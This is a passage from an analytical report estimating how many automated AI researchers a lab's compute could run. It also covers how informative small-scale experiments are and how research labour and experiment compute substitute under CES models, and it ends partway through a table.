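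Some questions at a frontier lab can't be settled with models this small. Whitfill and Wu argue that experiments need more compute as the largest models grow, because researchers have to test ideas at close to full scale. They measure a lab's capacity for near-frontier experiments by dividing its research compute by the compute for a frontier training run. A half-hour run on one H200 is far below that scale. It costs $1, while even a thousandth of GPT-4.5's estimated training cost is $390,000.

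Small experiments can lead to methods that work on larger models. In the August study, the selected methods kept their benefits on models up to 4.7 times as large, but according to Clark, the April project's result did not carry over to a production model. A lab that wants to use such a method has to pay for larger-scale tests that the original project didn't include.

Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, so researchers might need many long runs to observe them reliably. The same team deliberately kept its experiments short when it tried the approach on an early version of Opus 4.8. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 5, could write training data but could not change the training method. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one used only about 2,400 examples. These were brief fine-tuning runs, and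 testing a new way to pretrain a frontier model like this one would take far more compute.

### The same search with experiments 100 times larger

To see how much the size of the experiments matters, suppose each experiment in the August study needed 100 times as much compute, while the agents did the same amount of reading, reasoning and coding. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, so a hundredfold increase could mean a model with 20 billion parameters instead of 2 billion, trained on ten times as much text. That model would still be far smaller than the largest ones. For simplicity, suppose the compute used for scoring also grows a hundredfold.

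| | Original search | Experiments 100 times larger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token cost | $960 | $960 |
| GPU-hours | 150 | 15,000 |
| Experiment cost | $300 | $30,000 |
| Total | $1,260 | $30,960 |
| Agents' share of the total | 76% | 3% |
| Experiment cost per $1 of tokens | $0.31 | $31 |

When the total budget is fixed, this changes how much of the experiment money would go to adding agents. In the original search, adding a third more agents would use all of it, while in the larger version, doubling the number of agents would use only 3 percent. The same hundredfold increase gives a ratio of $35 for the personality project and $5.60 for the TabPFN project, so the result depends on the kind of research as well as scale.

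Token use would change somewhat. A half-hour training run would take 50 hours on one GPU, longer than the entire original 48-hour search. To finish in 48 hours, the five agents would need an average of more than 300 GPUs between them. With fewer GPUs, they would spend much of their time waiting. This would use few tokens, though they could use more by checking their code and planning the next run more carefully. Even if token use tripled, tokens would make up only about 9 percent of the total cost.

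OpenAI's estimated spending falls between the two versions. With 3,000 researchers, the middle estimate for August put agents at 6 percent of research and development compute excluding final runs, which leaves about $16 of other compute for every dollar of agents. The original search spent 63 cents on experiments for every dollar of agents, after removing a 50 percent margin from the token price. Its experiments would need to be about 25 times larger to match OpenAI's ratio. This probably overstates how much larger OpenAI's experiments are for each unit of agent work, because the other 94 percent of its compute also goes to synthetic data and to experiments that people design and run with little help from agents.

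## How many automated researchers a given amount of compute can run

Once a lab has set aside compute for research inference, a simple formula gives the size of the workforce:

number of researchers = software efficiency × inference compute ÷ compute per researcher

Inference compute is the lab's total capacity multiplied by the share that runs automated researchers. Compute per researcher is the amount one automated researcher needs with the software available on a reference date. It depends mainly on the model's size and how many tokens the researcher processes each second. Software efficiency starts at 1 on the reference date and rises as better software does the same work with fewer chips. If a lab replaces its model with an equally good one half the size, it can record the gain as higher software efficiency or as lower compute per researcher, but recording it as both would count the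 gain twice.

Some tasks need far more computation than others, so no single figure for compute per researcher fits all of them. The number of copies also doesn't indicate which tasks they can do. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, therefore separates the number of "digital worker" equivalents from the share of tasks that AI can perform. A lab might have enough chips to run a million copies and still need people for half of its research.

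### From chips to workers at OpenAI

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* does a calculation of this kind for October 2025, using all of OpenAI's inference compute, including the chips that served customers. It starts from about 480,000 H100-equivalents, which at realistic utilization perform about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, based on ChatGPT's message counts, is about 20 trillion, and the median of the combined estimate is 19 trillion.

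The conversion from tokens to workers is much less certain. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI's output of 19 trillion tokens a day would equal the work of 80 million people. But in METR's tests, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At 0.8 to 8 million tokens per eight-hour day, the same output would equal the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI's overall median estimate is 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

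At the median, each H100-equivalent runs about 15 workers, so a lab with 5,000 H100-equivalents for research inference could run 73,000 workers. The interval ranges from less than one worker per chip to more than 600. The estimate covers only workdays of tasks that GPT-5 can already do, so 73,000 workers are far from equivalent to 73,000 human researchers.

An older method divides the available compute by the estimated speed of a human brain, about 10^15 operations a second. This gives about 100,000 workers for all of OpenAI's inference chips. Epoch AI describes that as 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is only 70 times larger.

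### AI 2027's calculation

Dean estimates the workforce of a leading AI company in 2027 from its chips' memory instead of their arithmetic. In this estimate, the company has about 7 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter and uses 6 percent of them, or about 400,000, for research inference. Dean keeps this share low to leave compute for experiments. The 400,000 H100-equivalents amount to 4,000 of the specialized inference chips that Dean expects the company to build. By the fourth quarter, the company has 10,000 of these chips for research inference.

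To produce each new token, a chip uses memory bandwidth to fetch the model's weights and the key-value cache. The cache holds intermediate results for all the earlier text in a copy's context, so the model doesn't have to process that text again. To save bandwidth, the software runs many copies in a batch and fetches the weights once to produce the next token for all of them, but each copy needs its own cache.

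Dean assumes a model with 10 trillion parameters, based on a projected training run 1,000 times as large as GPT-4's and a rule that parameters grow with the square root of training compute. Multiplying the 200 billion active parameters that Dean attributes to GPT-4o by the square root of 1,000 gives 6.3 trillion, so rounding up to 10 trillion makes the weights about 60 percent larger. At half a byte per parameter, 10 trillion parameters take up 5 terabytes (TB). Each inference chip holds 17.8 TB and can fetch 720 TB a second.

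Dean then works out two extreme ways to use 1,000 of these chips.

- **Many copies.** Each chip holds the whole model. After the weights and a 1.8 TB reserve, 11 TB remains for caches, which Dean calculates is enough for 440 copies with an average context of 20,000 tokens. Producing one token for each copy means fetching 5 TB of weights and 11 TB of caches. The chip can do this 45 times a second, so 1,000 chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second.
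- **Few fast copies.** Ten chips share one instance of the model and run a batch of only ten copies, so 1,000 chips run 1,000 copies. Each step fetches about 5.3 TB, and ten chips together can fetch 7,200 TB a second, so each copy produces about 1,350 tokens a second.

The first arrangement produces 440,000 × 45 = 19.8 million tokens a second in total, and the second produces 1,000 × 1,350 = 1.35 million. The copies in the second arrangement are 30 times as fast, but together they produce about one fifteenth as many tokens because the batch is smaller. Each token requires 36 gigabytes (GB) of memory traffic when 440 copies share each fetch of the weights, and 530 GB when only ten do.

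Dean expects the company to choose something in between, and projects 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens a second on 4,000 chips in the first quarter of 2027. Those figures match an arrangement with four chips per instance and 300 copies per batch. It produces 69 million tokens a second, 13 percent less than the same chips would produce with as many copies as possible, but each copy is five times as fast. On these assumptions, a lab can make each copy much faster while losing little total output, as long as its batches stay large. In practice it would lose more, because chips that share a model have to exchange data at every step, and Dean acknowledges that the calculation doesn't fully account for this.

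### Checking the memory step

The figure of 440 copies per chip depends on an assumption that is easy to miss. Dean gives the model 250 layers and a width of 50,000, meaning that each layer represents a token with 50,000 numbers. The cache stores two such sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token in every layer. At half a byte per number, one copy's cache would be

20,000 tokens × 50,000 × 250 layers × 2 × 0.5 bytes = 250 GB

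and 11 TB would hold only 44 copies. Dean's footnote supplies the missing factor of ten. It assumes grouped-query attention, a design in which several of the model's attention heads (the parts that look up earlier tokens) share one set of keys and values. With tenfold sharing, the cache shrinks to 25 GB and 440 copies fit. Without sharing, 1,000 chips would run 44,000 copies, still at 45 tokens a second.

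Long contexts can undo this saving. If an agent's transcript grows steadily to 200,000 tokens before it starts a new session, its average length is 100,000 tokens, five times what Dean assumes. Each cache then averages 125 GB, and a chip has room for 88 copies.

Dean's calculation also covers only the tokens that a model writes. Research agents read a lot of code, papers and tool output. Processing this input, known as prefill, depends more on a chip's arithmetic speed than on its bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, which estimates how many tokens the world's chips could produce, models both reading and writing. Including prefill would reduce Dean's numbers, especially for agents that read much more than they write.

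Dean gives two different workforces for the end of 2027, both at a 6 percent share. The summary lists about 1 million copies, each producing 500 words (roughly 660 tokens) a second, while the detailed table lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. The summary's total output is therefore about two and a half times the table's. The table seems the safer source because its figures fit the memory calculation.

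Between the first and fourth quarters in that table, the model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion, but each chip produces only about 1.5 times as many tokens. The figures are consistent with caches that stay at 25 GB while the weights shrink. Once caches account for most of the memory traffic, shrinking the model increases tokens per chip by much less than the reduction in parameters.

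### Estimating the workforce from training compute

Forethought uses the compute that trained a frontier model to estimate how many copies of the model the same hardware could run after training ends. This shortcut needs no details about chips. For 2025, Forethought estimates that the number is probably in the hundreds of thousands, with each copy producing about ten words a second.

A standard approximation shows why the number is so large. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and inference takes about two, so the compute that trains a model on one token can generate three. If a cluster trains a model on D tokens in T seconds, it can later run

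copies = 3D ÷ (T × tokens per second per copy)

The size of the model cancels out of the calculation. With 15 trillion training tokens, a 90-day training run and 13 tokens (about ten words) a second per copy, the chips can run roughly 450,000 copies. This assumes that the chips are as productive in inference as in training. If bandwidth limits them to a third of their training productivity, the number falls to 150,000.

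The number of copies a lab can run on its training hardware rises as models grow. Under the scaling rule from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, a lab with 100 times the training compute should use a model ten times as large and ten times as much data. Each copy then takes ten times as much compute to run, so the hardware for the larger training run can support ten times as many copies. Forethought expects this growth to allow many millions of copies within a few years. It also expects that, by the time AI can automate all AI research, the copies' combined output will match that of millions of top human researchers.

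Forethought's and Dean's headcounts are closer than they look. Forethought counts all the chips from a training run, while Dean counts only the chips for research inference. In Dean's projection for early 2027, training runs use 30 percent of the company's compute, five times the share for research inference. Dean's copies are also much faster, and a headcount means little without the speed of each copy. The 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second produce as much text as about 5 million copies at ten words a second.

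### Copies, speed and research labour

Economic models often assume that twice as many copies of an AI model do twice as much work. Epoch AI, for example, treats any given model's output as proportional to inference compute in its analysis of why AI gives increasing returns to scale. The assumption is reasonable for answering customers' questions, since each answer is useful by itself. It is less reasonable for research, because copies can make the same discovery, they have to keep up with each other's results, and some can't start until others have finished.

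The parallelization penalty represents these losses as an exponent below 1:

research labour = speed × copies^λ

At λ = 1 there is no penalty. At λ = 0.5, a lab with 100 times as many copies gets 10 times the labour, and doubling the copies increases labour by only 41 percent. The extra copies still take as much compute from experiments as they would without a penalty.

The exponent doesn't apply to speed because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. A copy that thinks 100 times as fast can finish a long chain of reasoning in a hundredth of the time, but a hundred slower copies can't divide the chain among themselves because each step builds on the last. The formula overstates the benefit of speed when researchers have to wait for experiments, since a twelve-hour training run takes twelve hours no matter how fast the researcher thinks.

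Applying the formula to 1,000 of Dean's chips changes which arrangement looks best. The middle row below scales down the projection for early 2027.

| Copies | Tokens per second each | Labour at λ = 1 | Labour at λ = 0.8 | Labour at λ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 440,000 | 45 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 75,000 | 230 | 0.87 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,350 | 0.07 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

Without a penalty, the lab should run as many copies as possible. At λ = 0.5, the 1,000 fast copies do more research than the 440,000 slow ones, despite producing a fifteenth as many tokens. The two groups do equal amounts of research when λ is about 0.56. The middle arrangement does more research than the largest workforce whenever λ is below about 0.92, so even a mild penalty makes some extra speed worthwhile.

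The exponent for automated researchers is uncertain, and 0.5 is only an illustration. Forethought, which calls the penalty the "stepping on toes" effect, expects it to be smaller for AI systems than for people, because a lab can duplicate them exactly and let them share databases. But identical copies may be more likely than a group of people to have the same ideas, which would make the penalty larger. The exponent may also change with the number of copies, because the first ten can work on clearly separate problems but the hundred-thousandth may find few that no other copy is working on.

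According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, limits on parallelizing research could slow or prevent an explosion of progress if they remain after AI takes over AI research, depending on how tight they are. Epoch AI also notes that AI could speed up research without adding more simulated researchers, for example if each one becomes more intelligent, and that a lab can invest in ways to make research easier to divide.

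### The cost of longer reasoning

A model that reasons longer before each action may make better decisions, but it also uses more tokens per action. In Epoch AI's figures, a person thinks through about 30,000 tokens in an hour, while GPT-5 needs 3 to 33 times as many to do an hour of human work. At a fixed speed, a model that needs ten times as many tokens takes ten times as long, so matching one human researcher takes ten times as many chips, even before any parallelization penalty.

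Longer reasoning can also use up memory. Suppose that agents on Dean's chips write twice as many tokens for each action, and that keeping this reasoning doubles their average context to 40,000 tokens. Each cache grows to 50 GB, so only 220 copies fit on a chip, each still generating 45 tokens a second. With half as many copies, each acting half as often, the chip completes a quarter as many actions. A scaffold that discards old reasoning avoids most of the extra memory use, though the agent may later have to repeat some of that reasoning.

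Forethought allows for a much more extreme case, in which the first systems that can automate all AI research might have to think for thousands of seconds to do what a person does in one. At a ratio of 1,000 to 1, 5 million copies that think at human speed would do the work of 5,000 people. Forethought doubts that this ratio would apply to the whole workforce. By the time AI can match experts on the hardest research tasks, it should be far better than them at many others, and human researchers could concentrate on the tasks that take AI the most compute.

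A lab can also reduce the compute each researcher needs by using more compute for training. Epoch AI's analysis of returns to scale lists two ways to do this: training a model for longer than would be optimal for training compute alone, and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Long reasoning and repeated attempts do the reverse, saving training compute but using more inference. Epoch AI roughly estimates that ten times as much training compute can cut inference compute by about a factor of ten at the same performance, though only within a range of a few orders of magnitude. A lab that expects to run hundreds of thousands of researchers for months therefore has good reason to do extra training first.

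## How much compute an informative experiment needs

A lab that can run hundreds of thousands of automated researchers still needs compute for their experiments. These experiments test whether a change to a model or its training would help in a final training run. The most reliable test would be to train the full-size model twice, with and without the change, but each idea would then take as much compute as two final runs. Labs therefore test ideas on smaller models and predict the effect at full size. The smaller these tests can be while still being accurate, the more ideas a lab can test with a fixed amount of experiment compute.

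### From small models to a final run

Researchers usually try a change on small models first. If it helps, they train models of several sizes and fit a scaling law, which relates a model's loss (its error in predicting text) to its size and training data. A common form is

loss = ε + a ÷ p^α + b ÷ d^β

where p is the number of parameters and d is the number of training tokens. The constant ε is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and dataset become. Researchers estimate ε and the other constants from the small runs and use the formula to predict the loss of a larger model. They then repeat the test at larger sizes, and a change that still helps can go into the final run.

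The larger tests can take a long time. In the year before it trained GPT-4.5, OpenAI did several large derisking runs, according to the Japanese site Timewell. It started from GPT-4's design, added new elements one at a time and checked that each still helped as the scale grew. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale" (quoted in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites this kind of testing as one reason most of labs' compute spending goes to experiments.

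Small runs can look less informative than they are when their hyperparameters are poorly tuned. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters, trying many random choices of these settings. With 4 or 16 choices per model size, they could not fit a usable scaling law. With 64, the law was visible but gave poor predictions for larger models, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models were also harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the random choices came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million.

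Thorough tuning takes little compute at these sizes. If the amount of data grows in proportion to the model, compute grows with the square of the model's size, so one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. Trying 256 settings on the smallest model therefore takes 1/256 of the compute of one billion-parameter run.

### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose a final run costs $400 million, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, and the lab has $2 billion a year for experiments, the low end of the range for OpenAI in 2024. The table shows how many experiments the lab could run if they were all the same size.

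| Compute, as a share of the final run | Model size, as a share of the final model | Cost of one experiment | Experiments per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/1000 | about 1/32 | $400,000 | 5,000 |
| 1/100 | 1/10 | $4 million | 500 |
| 1/10 | about 1/3 | $40 million | 50 |

In practice the lab would mix experiment sizes. It could try 1,000 ideas at the smallest size, then repeat the best 100 at the middle size and the best 10 at the largest. Each stage would cost $400 million, for a total of $1.2 billion. If each idea needed four runs per stage, for instance to try different hyperparameters, the total would be $4.8 billion, more than the lab could afford. If only the largest experiments were informative, the lab could test at most 50 ideas a year, no matter how many its researchers proposed.

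### Gains that grow or disappear with scale

Some changes help large models much more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured this with the compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs a tenth as much compute as an old one to reach the same loss, the gain is 10. They compared Transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced. All the models were small, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters. They also trained a "retro" Transformer without several refinements that came after 2017.

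Those refinements gave about the same gain at every size. The modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, however, grew as the loss fell. It was 7.9-fold at a loss that a Transformer reaches with about 10^15 operations, and 29-fold at a lower loss. Gundlach and colleagues extend the trends to about 10^22 operations, the compute of a notable model in 2023, and attribute a 352-fold gain at that scale to the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers.

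They attribute another 3.7-fold gain to a correction of the scaling laws. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that labs should increase model size much faster than training data. The Chinchilla rule replaced that advice in 2022 with equal growth of both, but until then labs had trained large models on too little data. Later studies traced the disagreement to choices that distort the results of small runs in particular, such as how to count parameters. Changes that help equally at every scale add a 2.6-fold gain, which brings the total to about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of that total on a logarithmic scale.

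These totals rest on a long extrapolation. As Epoch AI points out, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the estimate for 2023 extends the trend by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each design but acknowledge that more extensive tuning might have made LSTMs scale better. That is a serious possibility, given how many settings Lourie and colleagues had to try before a law appeared.

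Other gains shrink with scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. The best group was 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the standard optimizer, on models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. The ranking of optimizers can change too. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), some methods that beat AdamW on smaller models with large batches of data lost their advantage at 720 million parameters, while another, MARS, rose to second place.

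Small experiments can sometimes find gains that grow with scale. The Transformer was already well ahead of the LSTM in tiny runs. A comment on the LessWrong version of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives three major advances as examples: the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token) and multi-query attention (which saves memory during inference). Researchers found all three with about 10^19 operations, roughly a ten-millionth of a recent frontier run.

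*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half needed no more compute than training GPT-2. All the experiments in the original Transformer paper together took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which one H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed could do in 28 hours, for $56 at $2 an hour.

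Both lists contain only ideas that succeeded, not those that looked promising in small runs and then failed. Barnett also doesn't count the failed experiments behind each success or most of the later tests at larger scale. The important missing number is the share of small-scale successes that still work at larger scale. If one in ten does, a lab has to run ten large tests for every improvement it adopts. If each test is a tenth of the final run's size, the ten together use as much compute as the final run.

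Small runs can also miss good ideas. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that some innovations that help large models barely help small ones, or even make them worse. Epoch AI thinks that training a model as weak as GPT-2 to reason at length would plausibly have been a waste of time, though such training became important at GPT-4's scale. Benchmarks cause a similar problem. According to *Signal and Noise* (2025), developers routinely use small models to choose the mix of training data, but on some benchmarks only models trained with a lot of compute score better than chance. On those benchmarks, a small model can't show which mix is better.

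### Are near-frontier experiments the scarce input?

The full form of Whitfill and Wu's measure of near-frontier experiments is

E = x × research compute ÷ final-run compute

where x is the benefit of extrapolating from smaller runs. If experiments at a thousandth of the final run's size are reliable, x is 1,000. In the example above, experiment compute is five times the cost of the final run, so the rows of the table correspond to an x of 1,000, 100 and 10. By this measure, a lab that increases its research compute and its final run tenfold can run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

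In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson argues against treating the number of near-frontier experiments as a bottleneck. He says researchers may be able to extrapolate from runs that use a smaller and smaller fraction of a lab's compute. He also notes that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. Davidson argues that if these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

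Barnett's data support part of this argument. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount of compute, the number of operations used to develop an innovation grew 2.53-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1-fold a year in the training compute of notable models. At those rates, the experiments behind a typical published innovation shrink by 38 percent a year relative to notable training runs, yet useful innovations have kept appearing. The comparison is rough, because companies may run the large tests privately after a method is published.

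It is less clear that near-frontier experiments became scarcer inside the leading labs. Davidson compares training runs with the whole world's compute, but a lab's own research budget may have kept pace with its final runs. By Epoch AI's spending estimates, OpenAI's experiments in 2024 cost four to nine times as much as its final runs. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for earlier years to show whether this ratio had fallen. In their regressions, they applied the press figure of one to three to every lab and year.

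Estimates of past progress in compute efficiency are too imprecise to rule out a slowdown. According to Epoch AI, published estimates of the yearly reduction in pretraining compute needed for a given capability range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold, including error bars. Its own best guess, which also covers post-training, is 10-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The rate could have halved over the decade without showing up in such data. Some estimates couldn't have detected a slowdown because they assume that efficiency grows at a constant rate.

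Labs hired many more researchers during the same decade, which could also have hidden a slowdown. Suppose, for example, that research output is proportional to the square root of the product of the number of researchers and the number of near-frontier experiments. If the number of experiments falls to a quarter while the number of researchers quadruples, output stays the same. Without the hiring, it would have halved. Hiring could not have hidden a hard ceiling, because at a ceiling extra researchers add nothing. So if near-frontier experiments did become scarcer while progress continued, labs had probably not reached a ceiling, but the scarcity may still have slowed progress a lot.

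Growth in training compute could have hidden a slowdown in discovery even more completely. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that share a design but are trained with increasing compute. The series appears to become 63 percent more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't improve after the initial gain when compared with ordinary Transformers of the same scale. Part of the past decade's measured progress could therefore come from applying a few old discoveries to larger models. Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little, so this can't explain all the progress. It suspects that better data explain more of that recent improvement.

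The historical argument therefore counts against the strictest view, that progress requires a fixed number of near-frontier experiments. It is little evidence about a weaker bottleneck, in which losing those experiments makes each researcher less productive. Even this weaker bottleneck would make the split between agents and experiments matter.

### How more research labour could save compute

A lab with abundant researchers might need less compute for each useful result. Better researchers could raise x in the formula for E. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, which in effect assumes that AI systems extrapolate from small experiments no better than people do. If automated researchers could learn as much from runs at a ten-thousandth of the final run's size as people learn from runs at a thousandth, E would rise tenfold with no extra chips. Davidson expects abundant labour to save compute in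 several ways but gives no measurements.

Carefully checking an experiment for bugs before launch can prevent a useless result. These checks can save at most the compute that bugs now waste. If bugs waste a tenth of all experiment compute, perfect checks would let a lab do about 11 percent more useful work. The labs' public figures don't include this share.

If a lab could identify half of its runs as failures a quarter of the way through and stop them, it would save 37.5 percent of its compute. But stopping early can give the wrong answer. Wen and colleagues conclude that fair comparisons between optimizers require measurements at the end of training. One reason is that researchers usually lower the learning rate as a run progresses, so a run that ends before the rate has come down is a poor guide to the finished model. When Lourie and colleagues included learning rate decay, their scaling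 law's squared error in predicting larger models fell by 98 percent.

Reusing results reduces the number of runs a lab needs. Testing ten changes separately takes 20 runs, one with and one without each change. If all ten tests share a baseline, they take 11 runs, which is 45 percent fewer. Automated researchers could also search every past experiment before they start a new one. But old results don't show how changes will work together, so the lab still has to run the combination. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains of the changes they tested, the product was 21.7-fold, but the measured gain from using all of them was 7.9-fold.

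Choosing better ideas to test could save more compute, because most ideas fail. If the success rate rises from one idea in 100 to one in 20, the lab needs a fifth as many tests per success. There is little evidence on how well current agents choose. The agents working on jailbreaks in the August study left most of their proposed methods untrained, so nobody can tell whether they discarded the right ones. A lab could also direct more labour to ideas that need few experiments. A quarter of the innovations in Barnett's list took negligible compute to develop, often because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers can check them without a full training run. They can still need many chips for a short time. ZeRO, for example, which spreads the memory needed for training across chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

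The clearest example with published numbers of how smaller experiments can save compute is a test by Lourie and colleagues of where to put a Transformer's normalization layers. These layers keep the numbers inside the model in a stable range. The original Transformer had them after each main operation, and researchers took nearly three years to establish that they work better before it. Lourie and colleagues compared the two designs at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, with 128 to 512 runs for each design at each size. By their compute ratios, all these runs together used as much compute as 4.6 runs with a billion parameters, and the largest size accounted for 86 percent of it. Tuning both designs with 128 runs each at a billion parameters would have used 55 times as much, although larger models need less tuning.

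This example probably overstates what small runs can do for a new question, because the researchers already knew the accepted answer. Their extrapolations also depended on how they treated irreducible loss. When they estimated it separately for each design, the older design appeared to do better at sizes beyond those they tested, but when they assumed it was the same for both, the newer design stayed ahead. They had to choose by judgement rather than by formula, and they picked the newer design partly because it was easier to tune and performed better within the range they had tested.

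The method is also limited for improving training data. Models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities only if they learned from the same data, so a lower loss on a different dataset doesn't show that a model is more capable. Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend their approach for changes to the model and leave data research as an open problem. If most software progress comes from better data, as Epoch AI suggests it may, small experiments are least reliable for the research that has contributed most.

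## How researchers and experiments combine

When a lab doubles its research labour and leaves experiment compute unchanged, research should speed up by somewhere between nothing and a factor of two. The result depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Most attempts to put numbers on this use the CES function, a standard formula in economics for the output from two inputs:

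Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is experiment compute, L is research labour and Y is the pace of software progress. The weight α measures how much experiments matter at the starting point. If K and L both start at 1, a 1 percent increase in K raises Y by α percent, and a 1 percent increase in L raises it by (1 − α) percent.

The exponent ρ determines how readily one input replaces the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a lab minimizing the cost of the same research will use σ percent more compute per researcher. At σ = 0, the lab can't change the mix, and extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. At σ = 1, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas, Y = K^α × L^(1−α). Above 1, the inputs substitute well enough that research could continue without any experiments.

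Whitfill and Wu define L as the number of human researchers plus the number of automated researchers that the inference chips can run, so each copy counts as one person. A copy that only writes code should count for less. In a July note on how much AI helps researchers, METR (2026) uses Cobb-Douglas and CES functions to combine the code a researcher produces with the rest of the job. If coding is half of the job and AI multiplies code output a hundredfold, research labour rises tenfold under Cobb-Douglas but less than twofold under CES with ρ = −1.

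### The ceiling

Suppose K and L are both 1 today, so Y is also 1. Labour then grows without limit while experiment compute stays at 1. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as L grows, and only α remains inside the brackets. The pace of progress therefore approaches

ceiling = α^(1/ρ)

times today's pace. At α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32. The table gives the ceiling for several values of ρ, along with the pace that a lab would reach with 10, 100 and 1,000 times as much labour.

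| ρ | σ | Ceiling at α = 0.5 | 10 × labour | 100 × labour | 1,000 × labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | about 6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | about 1,000 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 |
| 0 | 1 | none | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |

With ten times the labour, the rows from ρ = −0.4 to 0 differ by less than a third, but they differ much more after far larger increases. Davidson, whose Forethought note applies these ceilings to AI research, says that values between −0.2 and 0 give similar predictions until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. They seem to diverge earlier in the table, where progress with 1,000 times the labour is already three times as fast at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.2.

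Davidson sets α at 0.5 throughout and treats it as less important than ρ, but α has a large effect on the ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues show how to estimate α from a lab's spending. If the lab buys the cheapest mix of inputs, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when that input grows 1 percent. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. If the other two thirds were compute and research had the same cost structure, α would be about 0.67. The ceiling would then fall from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2, and from about 6 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4. A lab that already spends most of its research budget on experiments has less to gain from extra labour. If a lab isn't buying the cheapest mix, its spending still reflects what its managers believe about the value of each input.

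The parallelization penalty can lower the ceiling too, depending on where it enters the formula. Whitfill and Wu apply it to the whole function, so progress is proportional to Y^λ. At λ = 0.5, a ceiling of 32 becomes 5.7. If the penalty applies only to labour, because copies duplicate one another's ideas, the ceiling stays at 32, but the lab needs 10,000 times as much labour to reach the pace it would otherwise get from 100 times as much.

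### Estimating σ from labs' choices

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ for frontier AI labs. They assumed that each lab chose the cheapest mix of researchers and research compute, which leads to the equation

ln(K ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + constant

where H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. The slope of the line is σ. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and labs use ten times as much of it per employee, σ is 1. If they use a hundred times as much, σ is 2.

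The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with one observation per lab and year. The regressions use 27 observations, although the years listed for the four labs add up to only 25. Headcounts come from a commercial database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Some wages come from financial statements and the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu priced compute at the rental rate of the chips each lab was probably using at the time.

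They then estimated a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments instead of the amount of compute. This adds the compute used for training, T, to the equation:

ln(K ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant

In the version with raw compute, the estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. In the version with near-frontier experiments, it was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make researchers and experiments perfect complements.

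| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
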